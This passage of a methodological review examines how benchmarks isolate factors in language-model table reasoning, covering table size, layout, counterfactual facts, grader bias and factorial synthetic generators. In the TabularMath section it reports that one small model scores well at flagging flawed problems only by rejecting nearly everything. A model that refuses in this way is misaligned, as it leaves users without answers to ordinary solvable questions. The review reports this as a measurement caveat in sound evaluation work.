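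Du and colleagues found further evidence by testing a remedy, in which Mistral first recited the relevant text and then solved the problem in a new, short prompt. On word problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised its accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Some of the gain came from the extra step itself, because reciting also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no filler. But it reduced the loss due to length from 35 points to less than 10.

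The effect was much smaller in the larger commercial models. With blank filler, GPT-4o summed the variables perfectly at every length and lost at most 8.5 points on any task. Gemini 2.0 lost at most 11 points and improved on the word problems. Claude, an exception, lost 67.6 points on multiple-choice questions, but the paper prints identical figures for Claude on two other, quite different tasks, so at least one row is probably a mistake. Du and colleagues did not run the recitation check on these models, which sometimes refused to recite a long input.

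This makes prompt length a plausible cause of table errors in small models but a doubtful one in large models. It also fits *RADAR*, where the code agents performed well with 16,000 tokens of input. A researcher could test this directly by adding blank space before a small table until the prompt is as long as one with a large table. Any further drop in performance with the real large table would then have to come from its contents.

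### Rearranging the same contents

Changes of layout are easier to interpret than changes of size because they can leave the facts and the correct answer unchanged. Xing and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of their tables but kept the three leftmost columns in place, because these usually name what each row is about. Accuracy fell, even though the order should make no difference for most questions. Shuffling columns lowered accuracy more than shuffling rows did.

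Wang and colleagues transposed tables, so that rows became columns. This lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on content questions from 67.3% to 57.1% when the tables were in Markdown, but made almost no difference when they were in HTML (65.1% and 66.3%). Here, the effect of format depends on orientation, and vice versa.

Changing a table's format can accidentally change the question. When asked to find cells by position in tables with several levels of headings, DeepSeek-R1 found 72.4% in Markdown and 9.6% in HTML. Such tables often have merged cells, which can be written once in HTML and stretched across several columns. Which cell is in the "fourth column" may then depend on whether a stretched cell counts once or several times. Differences in how columns are counted probably explain some of the 63-point gap.

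### One paper with two designs

*Same Content, Different Representations* contains a real experiment and a set of breakdowns of its results, and describes both as isolating individual factors. Its benchmark, RePairTQA, has 1,628 questions from three existing collections.

The experiment varies table layout. For each table, GPT-4o picked several columns and wrote sentence templates for them, such as "{product} is sold by {supplier} for {price}". A program filled in the templates for every row and replaced the chosen columns with a single column of the resulting sentences. Each question therefore has two tables with the same facts, one with separate columns and one with part of its contents in prose.

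The paper compares models that read the table with pipelines that translate the question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and let a database find the answer. Weaver is a hybrid that uses both:

| | Separate columns | Partly prose | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading | 45.4% | 41.9% | −3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading | 52.1% | 50.8% | −1.3 |
| Weaver, hybrid | 62.2% | 57.7% | −4.5 |
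| Basic text-to-SQL pipeline | 69.1% | 38.7% | −30.5 |
| XiYan, text-to-SQL | 69.6% | 24.1% | −45.5 |

The questions and facts are the same in both versions, so differences in difficulty between items can't explain the losses. The large losses occur because the edit removes columns that queries need. For example, a query that sorts suppliers by account balance needs a column of balances, while GPT-4o can read the balance in a sentence. As with size in *RADAR*, the effect of layout depends on the tools, but here the method that runs code loses more.

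The edit changes more than the layout, because sentences are longer than bare values and can explain an obscure column name. An additional test on short tables suggests that such details matter little for GPT-4o. Its accuracy stayed between 42.2% and 46.5% regardless of how many columns, or which ones, were converted to prose. Accuracy was highest when only the columns relevant to the question were converted, perhaps because the sentences then pointed to the answer.

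The paper's other comparisons use different items, and the best of them is the comparison of table length. Short and long tables both come from BIRD, a collection of questions about databases, which the paper sorts into lookups and questions that need several operations. When tables had 100 rows or more, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 53.9% on lookups and from 46.9% to 21.3% on the other questions, so the mix of question types can't explain the fall. But the long tables contain different data and come with different questions. They may also be wider, which could matter because GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 52.8% on tables with up to five columns to 27.9% on those with more than 20. The paper doesn't report accuracy for combinations of length and width.

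The comparison for joins is weaker because the single-table and multi-table questions come from different collections. A join combines rows from two tables, for instance by matching customer numbers in a list of orders with those in a list of addresses. *Same Content, Different Representations* reports that the basic text-to-SQL pipeline scores 71.5% on single-table questions from BIRD and 82.3% on multi-table questions, all from MMQA, although the paper's detailed results average 80.1% for the multi-table group. The paper takes this rise as a sign that executable joins are a strength of SQL. That may be true, but an extra join shouldn't make a question easier.

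The detailed results allow a fairer comparison, limited to questions that need several operations and split by table length:

| | Short, one table (BIRD) | Short, several (MMQA) | Long, one table (BIRD) | Long, several (MMQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic text-to-SQL pipeline | 74.8% | 83.4% | 62.6% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o, reading | 46.9% | 53.4% | 21.3% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 76.6% | 82.4% | 41.3% | 35.5% |

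On short tables, the pipeline scores nearly nine points higher on the questions with several tables, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro also score about six points higher, although neither can run a join. Much of the pipeline's gain therefore probably reflects easier questions in MMQA. On long tables, the pipeline gains nine points while the other two lose a little, which is better evidence that SQL helps with joins. Even this result could depend on other differences between the collections.

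The comparison of label quality, including column names, has the same problem. The pipeline scores 87.4% on lookups in BIRD, whose tables are cleanly labelled, and 24.3% on lookups in TableEval, a multilingual collection of real-world tables with incomplete labels. The questions, subjects and possibly languages also differ between the two, though missing labels could well be the main reason for such a large gap. The hybrid method H-STAR scores higher on TableEval (88.2%) than on BIRD (75.8%), and it's hard to see how missing labels alone would help it.

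Researchers could turn both comparisons into experiments by editing the tables, as the paper already does for layout. To study labels, they could delete or garble the column names of the BIRD tables and ask the same questions again. To study joins, they could split one table into two, linked by a shared key, without changing the question or its answer.

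## Experiments that change the facts in a table

Changing the size or layout of a real table doesn't change its facts. A model that learned those facts in training can therefore give the right answer even if it misreads the table. If a table of countries lists Paris as the capital of France and the model answers "Paris", the score doesn't show whether it read the cell or remembered the fact from training.

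A counterfactual table is a real table in which a researcher has replaced selected facts with false but consistent ones, so that the table conflicts with what a model remembers. If the researcher changes a cell from Paris to Rome, a model that reads the cell will answer "Rome" and a model that relies on memory will answer "Paris".

Researchers usually report the gap between accuracy on the original table and accuracy on the altered one. Memory can produce this gap in two ways. Let r be the probability that the model works out the answer from the table, m the probability that it remembers the real answer when it fails to, and o the probability that memory overrides an answer it has worked out correctly. Leaving lucky guesses aside:

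accuracy on the original table = r + (1 − r)m

accuracy on the altered table = r(1 − o)

gap = (1 − r)m + ro

The gap between a model's scores on the original and altered tables has two parts. The model loses correct answers that came from memory, and its memory can now override answers it would have read correctly. Consider a model that can read 70% of the answers from the table, recalls half of the rest, and never overrides the table from memory. It scores 85% on the original table and 70% on the altered one. A model that can read 80% of the answers and recalls a quarter of the rest gets the same two scores if memory overrides 12.5% of the answers it can read. The second model is better at reading tables, but the two scores alone aren't enough to show it.

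### Changing the rules of a task

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, turned this kind of comparison into a general test of language models by changing the rules of a task instead of the facts in a table. Each of their 11 tasks has a default condition and at least one altered condition that requires the same kind of reasoning. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9. Other altered conditions use a version of Python that numbers list positions from 1 instead of 0, chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and logic problems whose premises contradict common sense.

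A model could fail an altered task because it misunderstood the new rule. To check this, Wu and colleagues added an easier question to each task. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given number, such as 20 after 18. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse on the altered tasks than on the default ones.

The four models tested mostly scored above chance in the altered conditions, so they could apply some of their skill to unfamiliar rules. But familiarity still mattered, since the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, even though these are closer to 10. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples of addition narrowed the gap but did not close it.

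Wu and colleagues concede that some altered tasks may be inherently harder. Base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are longer on average. A model asked for a note of a familiar tune in an unusual key might recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. Counterfactual tables largely avoid this problem, because a cell containing "Rome" is no harder to read than one containing "Paris".

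### A football database with false facts

Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, applied the idea to tables. Their benchmark, ContraTable, uses data from Transfermarkt, a website that tracks football transfers. They made a second version of the database and changed facts such as capitals, club stadiums, and players' citizenships, heights and dates of birth. For categories such as capitals, they reassigned the existing values one to one, so that every country got another country's capital. They changed numbers and dates only slightly. They did not change the records of transfers and games or the identifiers that link the tables.

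A small invented example in the same style shows how such swaps affect an answer:

| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship of Kylian Mbappé | France | Portugal |
| Capital of France | Paris | Rome |
| Capital of Italy | Rome | Lisbon |
| Capital of Portugal | Lisbon | Madrid |
| Capital of Spain | Madrid | Paris |

Suppose a table is edited to list Mbappé as a citizen of Portugal, with Madrid as Portugal's capital and Rome as France's. The correct answer to "What is the capital of the country where Mbappé holds citizenship?" changes from Paris to Madrid. A model that recalls both facts from memory will still answer "Paris". One that recalls his citizenship but reads the capital from the table will answer "Rome", and one that reads his citizenship but recalls the capital will answer "Lisbon". Each wrong answer indicates which facts the model recalled instead of reading from the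 table.

ContraTable has 214 question templates, and a program computes the reference answer for each one from both databases. Of the templates, 61 are lookups in a single table and 79 are joins, like the Mbappé question. The other 74 are temporal questions, where the model must first work out which rows matter, for instance by finding a player's last transfer before a given date. The prompt tells the model to use only the tables supplied and doesn't mention that some facts may be false.

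Wang and Liu report percentages, which convert exactly into numbers of right answers. These are the results for seven of their ten models, with the original database first in each pair:

| | Lookup (of 61) | Join (of 79) | Temporal (of 74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 60 → 61 | 75 → 70 | 70 → 66 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 61 → 61 | 75 → 67 | 57 → 43 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60 → 59 | 71 → 55 | 49 → 41 |
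| Gemma-4-E4B | 59 → 60 | 73 → 57 | 44 → 33 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 56 → 53 | 59 → 34 | 34 → 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 54 → 42 | 62 → 28 | 30 → 23 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 45 → 35 | 24 → 13 | 22 → 21 |

The lookups work much like the comprehension checks of Wu and colleagues. The four strongest models read false facts from a single table almost perfectly, so they can evidently use a table that contradicts what they learned in training. The false facts lower their accuracy when they have to combine tables.

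Some of the gaps come from very few questions. Gemini's accuracy on temporal questions fell from 94.6% to 89.2%, a difference of four questions. Even if only those four results changed, all four would change in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

### Does harder reasoning increase reliance on memory?

Wang and Liu conclude that models rely more on familiar knowledge as the reasoning gets harder. GPT-5.4-Mini fits this well, with gaps of 0, 10.1 and 18.9 percentage points on lookups, joins and temporal questions. But it is the only one of the ten models with its largest gap on temporal questions. Six have their largest gap on joins and three on lookups. Even for GPT-5.4-Mini, the increase from joins to temporal questions is 8.8 points with a margin of error of at least 11 points, so it could be due to chance.

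Wang and Liu point out that low starting accuracy explains some of the small gaps on temporal questions. Llama-3.2-3B lost only one temporal question, but it had originally answered only 22 of 74 correctly. After adjusting for this by dividing each loss by the number of questions the model originally got right, GPT-5.4-Mini and Gemma-4-E4B lost more on temporal questions than on joins. Qwen3.5-9B still lost less on temporal questions, at 16% compared with 23% on joins.

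Harder questions could also widen the gap without making a model any more inclined to use its memory. Suppose the model uses memory only when it fails to work out the answer, so that o = 0 in the formula. The score on the altered database then shows how often the model works out the answer. GPT-5.4-Mini failed 12 joins on the altered database, and its score on the original was 8 higher, so memory would have supplied the right answer for about 67% of its failures. On temporal questions, memory would have done so for 14 of 31 failures, or 45%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rates are 67% on joins and 24% on temporal questions.

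On this reading, harder questions produce more failures that memory could correct, but memory corrects a smaller share of them. This seems plausible because a model may well remember a player's nationality but is unlikely to have memorised how many transfers meet some set of conditions.

The three levels also differ in more than reasoning difficulty. Every join involves at least two tables, so the prompt is longer and there are more rows to search. A join can also depend on more than one altered fact, as the Mbappé question does. If a model had a 3% chance of replacing each altered fact with the real one, it would get 3% of questions with one such fact wrong and about 9% of those with three. Its gap would grow even though its reliance on memory stayed the same. GPT-5.4-Mini's perfect score on lookups doesn't rule out a rate that low, because a model with a 3% error rate would get all 61 right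 about one time in six.

Temporal questions may involve fewer conflicts because Wang and Liu left the transfer and game records unchanged. This could help explain why most models have smaller gaps on temporal questions than on joins. The paper doesn't report how many altered facts each question depends on. To test the effect of reasoning separately, researchers could write multi-step questions about a single table and simple joins across several tables, with each question depending on exactly one altered fact.

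The pairs may not match perfectly either. Wang and Liu write that the wording of each question stays the same, but also that the program fills in a template's placeholders separately for each database. The questions in some pairs may therefore be about different players or clubs, and part of the difference within those pairs could come from that instead of the false facts.

### When the grader knows the real answer

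GPT-4o graded all the responses in ContraTable, and it was trained on text that says Paris is the capital of France. If it sometimes marks "Rome" wrong when the altered table makes "Rome" correct, the grading would create a gap between scores on the original and altered tables, even for a model that always answers correctly from the table.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found this kind of error in many models. They took questions from four datasets, replaced the reference answers with false ones and asked 13 models to mark answers against them. When the false reference was plausible, GPT-4o's marking accuracy fell by 8 to 22 points, depending on the dataset. The models often rejected answers that matched the false reference exactly. Detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem.

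ContraTable's results suggest that its grader did better than that. The grader, GPT-4o, accepted all 61 of GPT-5.4-Mini's answers to the altered lookups and all 61 of Gemini's. Unlike the graders in the other study, it also received the table rows that support each reference answer. Wang and Liu checked a selection of its decisions by hand and revised the instructions several times before the final run.

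The grader could still have made more mistakes on joins and temporal questions, where the supporting evidence is more complicated. It grades the explanation as well as the answer, so it has more chances to reject a response for a false statement. Eight wrong rejections on joins would produce GPT-5.4-Mini's entire gap at that level.

A program computes the reference answers, so another program could check many of the final answers without any knowledge of football. A newer grader would also help, since GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points when the reference was false in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

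### Real and fictional companies

Some benchmarks compare familiar and unfamiliar material without pairing the questions. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, tested models on 615 questions from business school cases, which describe a company's situation and ask students to analyse it. Of these questions, 370 concern real companies and 245 concern fictional ones. Averaged over GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the scores were:

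| | Real companies | Fictional companies |
|---|---|---|
| All 615 questions | 86.5% | 84.6% |
| The 87 finance questions | 85.9% | 70.9% |

Patel and colleagues attribute the small overall difference largely to finance. The averages support this, since both are between 86.6% and 86.7% without the finance questions. In six of the nine disciplines with enough questions to compare, the models did at least as well on fictional companies as on real ones.

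Patel and colleagues suggest that the models had already seen financial information about the real companies in public filings and the press. That would explain why the gap appears in finance, where remembering a revenue figure or share price could help, and not in a subject like leadership. But the questions about fictional companies differ from those about real ones, so they may just be harder.

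The questions about fictional companies may include a larger share of numerical questions, which make up 64 of the 87 in finance. Across the whole benchmark, scores on numerical questions were 5.9 points lower than on others after adjustment for discipline and question type. In the most extreme case, all 32 questions about fictional companies would be numerical, compared with 32 of the 55 about real ones. That would explain only about 2.5 points of the 15-point gap. Even then, scores on numerical questions in finance would have to be about 36 points lower than on the others to explain the whole gap.

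A more serious possibility is that the questions about fictional companies are harder in ways the labels don't record. Each case supplies 2.6 questions on average, so these 32 questions may come from only about a dozen cases, and a few unusually hard cases could lower the average score. Chance may also explain part of the gap in finance, because it is the largest of the nine disciplines' gaps and the largest gap is the most likely to be inflated by chance. Remembered company figures should help in accounting too, but the gap there was only 2.7 points.

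In the same paper's regression, fictional cases score 1 point lower than real ones after adjustment, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.606). But the regression estimates a single effect across all disciplines, so it doesn't rule out a large effect in finance.

A much better test would be a paired edit, in which researchers take the finance cases about real companies, replace the names, change the figures consistently and ask the same questions again. If the score fell from 86% to near 71%, familiarity with the companies would convincingly explain the gap. If it barely moved, the fictional cases were probably harder.

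### Recall, surprise or a harder problem

Even with perfectly matched questions, an accuracy gap doesn't show that a model recalled the old answer, because false facts can lower accuracy in other ways. A strange value may lead the model to treat the whole table as faulty, including cells it would otherwise have used. The edit can also accidentally make the question harder. If two players' heights change from 180 and 190 centimetres to 184 and 186, for example, a question about who is taller needs a more careful reading.

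Invented names help separate these explanations, because a model has memorized nothing about a player who doesn't exist. In the earlier formula, accuracy on a table with invented names should be close to r, as long as the new names are as easy to read as the old ones. The drop from real to invented names then measures how much memory helped, (1 − r)m. Any further drop, from invented names to real names with false values, measures how much memory hurt, ro.

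In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) built two matching collections of encyclopedia-style articles. One uses real names, and the other replaces them consistently, so if Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The facts connect in the same way in both collections, and the questions match too. Models did better with the real names even when they could look up the articles. Gu and colleagues also explain that testing only the invented version wouldn't show why a model fails, because the reasoning may be too hard or the model may lack knowledge that it normally relies on.

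Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, also examined the wrong answers. They edited the introductions of 100 articles, most of them from Wikipedia, replacing real names with invented ones and changing the numbers and dates under rules that kept each text consistent. The mathematics benchmark GSM-Symbolic changes the names and numbers in word problems, and *MemoReason* extends this method to whole documents. Each article has 12 questions and ten altered versions.

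All nine models did worse on the altered documents, by 1.3 to 5.3 points overall. On questions that required reasoning and had a new answer after the edit, they lost 6.5 to 8.1 points. When they got such a question wrong, they gave the original answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave about 230 more wrong answers to these questions than it would have at its accuracy on the real documents, but only about seven of its wrong answers were the original answer.

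Invented names are unlikely to prompt a model to recall the real fact, so a low rate is perhaps unsurprising. Tighidet and colleagues also ran a test closer to a counterfactual table, giving four models documents that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The rate was still only about 2% to 3%.

Recall of the final answer therefore explains very little of the loss in this benchmark. It could matter more in ContraTable, because a capital city is probably much easier to remember than most of the figures in an encyclopedia article. Counting only repeated final answers would also miss cases where a model uses a remembered fact at an earlier step, as with the "Rome" and "Lisbon" answers in the Mbappé example.

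Another part of the study replaced different proportions of the names and values. Claude scored 95.7% on the real documents, 91.9% with 80% of the details replaced and 92.3% with all of them replaced. If the fully invented version measures r, most of Claude's loss comes from no longer being able to use memory, and conflict with remembered facts adds at most about half a point. The 0.4-point rise between 80% and full replacement could also be chance. However, the test may understate the harm from conflict, because it replaced details at random and many questions would not have depended on a detail that contradicted memory.

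Unfamiliar details can also lower accuracy when the right answer stays the same. On 400 such questions, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lost 3.8 points when only the names changed and 0.6 when only the numbers and dates did. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost more from changed numbers and dates (4.5 points) than from changed names (1.7). A remembered final answer would still have been correct, so these losses must have another cause, such as confusion over the unfamiliar details or the loss of a familiar context.

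The grading experiments of Lee and colleagues give the best evidence on surprise, because they compared plausible and implausible false answers. On science questions, GPT-4o's marking accuracy fell by 22 points with plausible false references and by 49 with random ones of the same general type. When the false reference was instead the grader's own wrong answer, the models marked almost as accurately as with the true reference, so the swap did little harm unless the reference contradicted the model's own answer. Marking an answer is a different task from reading a table, but the same comparison would work with ContraTable. One version could list Lyon as the capital of France and another could list Nairobi.

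Wang and Liu read the explanations for the changed answers and found that many cited real-world facts. This is direct evidence of recall in some cases, but they don't report how many. They plan to ask the questions without tables to find out what each model already knows, and to check whether its wrong answers match the original database. A third version of the database, with invented players, clubs and countries, would show how much of each gap comes from losing the help of recalled facts and how much comes from those facts interfering.

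## Synthetic datasets in which each factor is set separately

When a researcher edits a real item, everything they don't change carries over from the original. Srivastava and colleagues suggested using simulated scenarios instead, in which a program generates the table, the question and the answer. The researcher can choose the level of each factor before generating the item.

### How a generator builds an item

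The simplified company accounts in *V-FiLLM* come from such a program. It builds an item in five steps:

1. It invents yearly accounts for 15 companies and keeps the figures plausible, for example by making costs a realistic share of revenue. Six of the companies go into the prompt.
2. It draws up a calculation in the form of a tree, whose depth the researcher has chosen. The tips of the tree are table cells, and each fork is an operation such as a subtraction or a growth rate.
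3. It fills in particular companies and years.
4. It translates the tree into English, starting from the tips.
5. It carries out the calculation to get the reference answer.

Nobody writes the answer by hand, so errors like the one beneath the Goldman Sachs table can't occur, but the English wording can still be ambiguous.

To remove confounding with a generator, the researcher has to cross the settings, which means making the same number of items for every combination of levels. Statisticians call this a factorial design. If the generator made large tables only for hard questions, the results would be as hard to interpret as those from collected data. In a crossed dataset, every table size has the same mix of question types, so P(z | size) = P(z), and the plain accuracy at each size equals what the adjustment formula would give. Overlap is guaranteed because no combination is missing. The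 program draws the remaining details, such as names and amounts, at random, so they differ between the groups only by chance.

### Two factors, four combinations

Suppose a researcher generates 800 items, 200 for each combination of table size and number of reasoning steps, and a model gets these scores:

| | Small table | Large table | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 96% | 90% | −6 |
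| Three steps | 80% | 50% | −30 |
| Effect of steps | −16 | −40 | |

The average effect of each factor is the mean of its two differences:

size: ½ [(90 − 96) + (50 − 80)] = −18 points

steps: ½ [(80 − 96) + (50 − 90)] = −28 points

The interaction is the difference between the two effects of size:

(50 − 80) − (90 − 96) = −24 points

If the two factors simply added up, three-step questions about large tables would score 96 − 6 − 16 = 74%. The actual score is 24 points lower. (Some textbooks halve this number and would report an interaction of −12.)

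With the uneven mix of questions in the earlier invented benchmark, the same model would score 92.8% on small tables and 58% on large ones, a gap nearly twice the average effect of table size.

Smaller tables would raise scores by 6 points on one-step questions and by 30 on three-step ones, so even the correct average of −18 describes neither type. A paper that reports "the effect of size" from a crossed design should therefore also report the four scores.

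Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating an average effect. With 800 items, the margin of error is about ±5 points for the effect of size and ±10 for the interaction, so measuring the interaction as precisely as the effect of size would take four times as many items.

### Word problems moved into tables

Some generators start from existing questions. In *Automated Text-to-Table for Reasoning-Intensive Table QA*, Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from GSM8K's arithmetic word problems, which they first called TabularGSM and later *TabularMath*. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the question is how much she earns. A language model moves the numbers from the text to a table row labelled "Janet" and puts letters in their place. A solver, a program for exact algebra, checks that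 the row and the new text still lead to the original answer.

The pipeline then surrounds Janet's row with irrelevant material. Easy tables get 10 rows about other people, Medium tables get 20, and Hard tables get 20 rows plus four extra columns with details such as heart rate. Each level has about 800 problems. Tian and colleagues tested 18 models, including these five, with the tables in Markdown:

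| | Original text | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.4% | 88.6% | 87.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4 | 94.5% | 85.5% | 78.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.5% | 77.9% | 70.2% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.3% | 73.2% | 55.6% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.3% | 50.8% | 30.6% | 18.8% |

The reasoning is the same at every level, so harder arithmetic can't explain the fall from Easy to Hard. But the levels don't each change a single factor. Going from Easy to Medium adds ten rows and may also change the order of the columns. The paper's summary lists column shuffling only for Medium and Hard, while its appendix lists it for all three levels. In the printed examples, the columns are in their original order in the Easy table but not in the Medium table.

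The move from Medium to Hard is easier to interpret because it only adds four columns. Its effect depends on the format. Qwen2.5-14B lost 15 points in Markdown, but only 6 in a format that repeats the column name beside every value. Extra columns probably do more harm when the model has to match each value to a heading many rows above it.

Tian and colleagues also varied rows and columns one at a time, using about 200 problems. With tables in Markdown, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 65% with 5 added rows to 36% with 30, and from 53% with 2 added columns to 35% with 10. The row series seems to include some irrelevant columns too, since at 20 rows the four Qwen3 models score within about 4 points of their results on Hard tables and 10 to 14 points below their results on Medium ones. If it does, the series measures the effect of adding rows to a table that is already wide.

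*TabularMath* doesn't set the number of reasoning steps, since each problem keeps its original reasoning. The paper uses the number of variables to measure reasoning when it cross-tabulates reasoning with table complexity. But every number in a problem also becomes a column, so this measure is tied to the table's width.

A further test comes closer to the two-by-two design. Tian and colleagues asked the Qwen3 models to look up a single value in tables of each level. These are the results for Qwen3-8B in Markdown:

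| | Easy tables | Hard tables | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one value | 93.0% | 82.2% | −10.8 |
| Solve the word problem | 73.2% | 47.3% | −25.9 |

Larger tables lower accuracy 15 points more on reasoning than on lookup (an interaction of −15 points), possibly because each word problem requires several lookups. If the model finds each value independently 93% of the time, it finds all four of Janet's numbers 75% of the time, and at 82% per value this falls to 46%. Those figures are close to the 73% and 47% in the table, so repeated lookup could account for the whole pattern in this model. It doesn't fit every model, since the same calculation predicts 19% for Qwen3-4B on Hard tables and the actual score was 42%.

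The interaction isn't consistent either. With column names repeated beside each value, Qwen3-14B lost 19 points on lookups and only 10 on word problems. For Qwen3-8B in Markdown, the interaction almost disappears when measured in odds instead of points, because harder tables cut the odds of a right answer to about a third on both tasks.

As in *RADAR*, table level also matters less when the model writes code. Without code, Qwen3-14B scored 78% on Easy tables and 62% on Hard ones. With code, it scored 60% and 61%, and these rose to 72% and 71% when the prompt also specified which values to retrieve. Code removed the effect of table size here, but the model still needed help choosing the right data.

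The program that controls the table can also introduce known flaws. The pipeline deletes a necessary value or adds a contradictory one, such as 12 eggs for sale when the other columns leave 9, and the model should then decline to answer. GPT-4 flagged 80% of the missing values and 21% of the contradictions. Qwen2.5-3B flagged 79% and 70%, but only because it rejected nearly everything, and it solved just 6% of the undamaged problems in the same set.

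The prompt for this test includes a warning that a problem may have no solution. DeepSeek-V3 solved 69% of the solvable problems in the set, compared with 88% on ordinary Medium tables generated the same way, so the warning probably greatly reduces accuracy.

### Logic puzzles with three settings

*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) sets reasoning separately as well, using logic puzzles generated from scratch. The benchmark appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. Each puzzle first describes several people, for example by the colour of their socks and the music they last listened to. It then gives a series of statements that change these attributes, such as "everyone in green socks now listens to electronic music". The model has to apply the statements in order and report one attribute of one person.

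The generator has three settings:

- Difficulty, from 1 to 10, controls the number of people, attributes and possible values, and how complicated a statement can be.
- Length is the number of statements: 20, 50, 100 or 250.
- The relevant share is the percentage of statements that change the person in the question, from 5% to 95%. The others are distractors, which have the same form but change only other people.

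Kaiser and colleagues crossed five levels of difficulty, four lengths and seven shares, which makes 140 combinations. They ran 13 models on 100 puzzles per combination and another nine, mostly commercial ones, on 10. For each model, they then fitted a logistic regression:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + β₁ · difficulty + β₂ · log₁₀(length) + β₃ · share + β₄ · share²

The table converts some of the coefficients into more familiar terms. The middle columns give the multiplier on the odds of a right answer, so a lower number means a larger drop in those odds. The last column gives the length at which the fitted accuracy drops to 50% when the other settings are at their averages.

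| | Length doubles | Difficulty rises by 1 | Length for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | × 0.21 | × 0.68 | 383 |
| o3 | × 0.28 | × 0.80 | 357 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | × 0.06 | × 0.66 | 153 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | × 0.37 | × 0.74 | 70 |
| Qwen3-32B | × 0.44 | × 0.75 | 54 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | × 0.87 | × 0.84 | under 1 |

Qwen3-1.7B seems the least sensitive to length only because it also fails most of the short puzzles. The figures of 383 and 357 are extrapolations beyond the longest puzzles. At 250 statements, GPT-5 still solved 76% and o3 solved 68%.

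Gemini 2.5 Pro's steep loss has a different cause. Kaiser and colleagues capped the prompt and reply together at about 32,000 tokens, and 317 of the model's 349 errors came from reaching that limit. The other 32 were wrong answers. For this model, the effect of length mostly reflects how much it writes before answering.

Whether length or difficulty has the larger effect depends on the range of each setting, as with the two factors in *TabularMath*. Kaiser and colleagues call length the dominant constraint, and over the full range, the fitted odds for Qwen3-32B fall about 20-fold with length and 14-fold with difficulty. If the longest puzzles had had 100 statements, the odds would have fallen only 7-fold with length, and difficulty would have had the larger effect.

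The regression in the 2025 preprint has no interaction terms. In their conference slides, Kaiser and colleagues report that difficulty and length together harmed performance more than their separate effects predict in 17 of the 22 models, and that difficulty also made distractors more harmful. They found no interactions for GPT-5 and o3, and suggest that these models handle the demands almost separately. The missing interactions are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because these two models attempted only a tenth as many puzzles as most of the others, which makes their margins of error about three times as wide. GPT-5 also made only 105 errors in 1,400 attempts, which makes an interaction hard to detect.

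The settings vary independently, but each one still changes several things. Raising the difficulty from 3 to 5 increases the number of people from three to five, the attributes from three to five and the possible values of each attribute from four to six. Statements also get longer, from an average of about 2 conditions and changes at difficulty 1 to 11 at difficulty 10, so 250 statements contain far more text at the higher level. Part of the measured effect of difficulty may therefore be an effect of prompt length.

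The share of relevant statements has a similar problem. With the length fixed, raising the share removes distractors but also adds relevant changes for the model to follow, and these have opposite effects on performance. This helps explain why most models did worst when 25% to 50% of the statements were relevant, and better at both extremes.

The existing puzzles could separate the effect of distractors from the effect of relevant statements. Puzzles with 50 statements of which 50% are relevant, 100 of which 25% are, and 250 of which 10% are all have 25 relevant statements, with 25, 75 and 225 distractors respectively. Comparing them would show the effect of adding distractors alone. Likewise, puzzles with 50 statements at 50%, 100 at 75% and 250 at 90% all have 25 distractors, with 25, 75 and 225 relevant statements, so comparing them would show the effect of adding relevant statements alone.

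### Number of steps and number of states

"Difficulty" can also combine properties that affect a model in different ways. In *Critical Thinking*, Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025) separated two of these properties using finite automata. A finite automaton is an abstract machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each symbol it reads either moves it to another state or leaves it in the same one.

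Checking whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". The string 00110 takes five steps, one per digit. A longer string takes more steps but needs only the same two states. Checking whether the number of ones in 00110 is divisible by three needs three states and still takes five steps.

Lee, Rush and Vafa described ten reasoning tasks in this way, including multi-step arithmetic and tracking swapped objects. They varied the numbers of steps and states and measured the length of each model's replies. For each combination, they found the reply length at which the model was most often right, which they call the critical length.

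Across 11 models, the critical length had an average correlation of 0.80 with the number of steps but only 0.23 with the number of states. The correlation with states varied widely, from −0.88 for a small DeepSeek model to 0.84 for Qwen2.5-32B, but the correlation with steps was higher in all 11 models. A researcher who combined steps and states into one difficulty score would have found a moderate relationship without seeing that it came mainly from the steps.

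The finding concerns only how long the best replies are. A model could still make more mistakes with more states, even if a longer reply wouldn't help.

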